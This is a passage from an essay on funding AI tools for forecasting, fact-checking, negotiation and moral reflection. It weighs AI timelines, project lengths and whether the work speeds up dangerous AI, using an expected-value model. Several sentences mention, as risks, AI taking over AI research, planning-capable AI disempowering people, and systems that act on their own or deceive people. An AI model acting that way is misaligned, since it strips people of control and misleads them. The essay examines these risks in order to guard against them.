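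Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, which measures AI systems' abilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model.

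The forecast moved a long way in three months and could move again. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues' different methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. But forecasters have often expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, so it would be unwise to assume that these dates are too early.

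Coefficient Giving had in mind projects lasting six months to two years. A project of that length that began in December 2026 would finish between June 2027 and December 2028. Many such projects would be too late to influence whether companies let AI take over AI research. Douglas conceded in 2025 that his plan for raising society's competence would fail if the intelligence explosion were really fast.

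A donor who is unsure when the critical decisions will come can favour short projects. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they come in 2027 and a 40% chance that they come later. A six-month project with a 20% chance of producing a useful tool is ready in either case. A two-year project with a 40% chance of success is ready only if the decisions come later, so its chance of helping is 16%. The longer project is better only if the chance of a later date is above 50%.

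Getting officials to use tools that already exist could be faster still. 80,000 Hours warns that if we wait for ordinary commercial development, good tools may arrive only after AI has become dangerous. A short timeline therefore strengthens the case for hurrying, though it also limits how much people can finish.

The forecast also assumes that companies do not slow down much. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and 80,000 Hours points out that people can push for slower AI and build protective tools at the same time. A negotiation or inspection tool that made a pause easier to agree on would leave more time for everything else. Tools for moral reflection may have later deadlines, because governments could settle the status of digital minds or the ownership of space after the intelligence explosion, if people were still in control and nobody had made those choices permanent.

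### Side effects on AI progress

Better reasoning is an AI capability. A system that predicts the consequences of policies well may also be good at planning, and 80,000 Hours worries that AI that excels at planning could disempower people. Dai has the same worry about strategically competent AI. One reply to Dai proposed building tools that help groups of people strategize better, which would be different work from training an AI to be a strategist.

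Forethought thinks the effect on AI research depends on the application. Negotiation tools are peripheral to AI research, so they could speed it up only by adding to excitement about AI and investment in it. They could also slow it down slightly by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Automating one field of research is more dangerous, because the methods may carry over to AI research. The table gives rough answers for several tools.

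| Tool | Who would pay for it anyway | How it might speed up dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of prices | Traders | Better planning by AI agents |
| Forecasts of rare disasters | Few buyers | Better planning by AI agents |
| Claim checkers | Some social networks | Very little |
| Negotiators | Companies arranging mergers | Very little, though they may learn to persuade |
| Reflection coaches for individuals | Hardly anyone | Very little |
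| AI that does strategy research | Governments and AI companies | Better planning and better ways to win human allies |

Coefficient Giving considered this problem before offering its grants and judged that the net effect would probably be good, because the sums were modest and the projects would mostly apply existing models instead of improving them. It also tried to avoid encouraging systems that act on their own or deceive people.

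Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Spending a few million dollars on fact-checkers would probably shift their arrival by much less.

### What the double benefit is worth

The two-factor model, which multiplies survival by flourishing, can show how large a side effect would have to be to matter. Suppose a set of tools raises survival from 80% to 81% and flourishing from 10% to 11%.

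| | Survival | Flourishing | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 80% | 10% | 0.0800 | – |
| Survival improves | 81% | 10% | 0.0810 | 0.0010 |
| Flourishing improves | 80% | 11% | 0.0880 | 0.0080 |
| Both improve | 81% | 11% | 0.0891 | 0.0091 |

Achieving both gains together is worth only 0.0001 more than the sum of the two separate gains. About 88% of the total comes from flourishing, because raising flourishing from 10% to 11% is a much larger proportional change than raising survival from 80% to 81%. Anyone choosing tools by this calculation would rank moral reflection well above forecasting.

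If work on the tools also speeds up AI, and this lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point, that chance returns to 80%. A tool that only improved survival would then have no net benefit, while one that also improved flourishing would still be worth 0.0080. Faster AI would have to lower the chance of survival by 8.3 points, from 81% to about 72.7%, to cancel both benefits.

That margin depends almost entirely on the gain in flourishing, which is the benefit with the weakest evidence. If the tools have only a one in ten chance of raising flourishing by the full point, and otherwise leave it unchanged, expected flourishing is 10.1% and a 1.8-point loss in survival cancels the whole benefit. The margin is also thin for people who are more optimistic about the future. If flourishing starts at 50% and rises to 51%, a 2.6-point loss in survival cancels the benefit.

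Nobody knows how much AI progress would cancel the one-point gain in the chance of survival. If each month of preparation added half a point, bringing dangerous AI forward by two months would cancel the whole gain, while bringing it forward by three days would cancel only 0.05 points. Building a fact-checker on top of an existing model is very unlikely to bring dangerous AI forward by two months, but discovering how to train AI well on questions without ground truth might, because AI companies would use the same method to train systems that choose which AI experiments to run.
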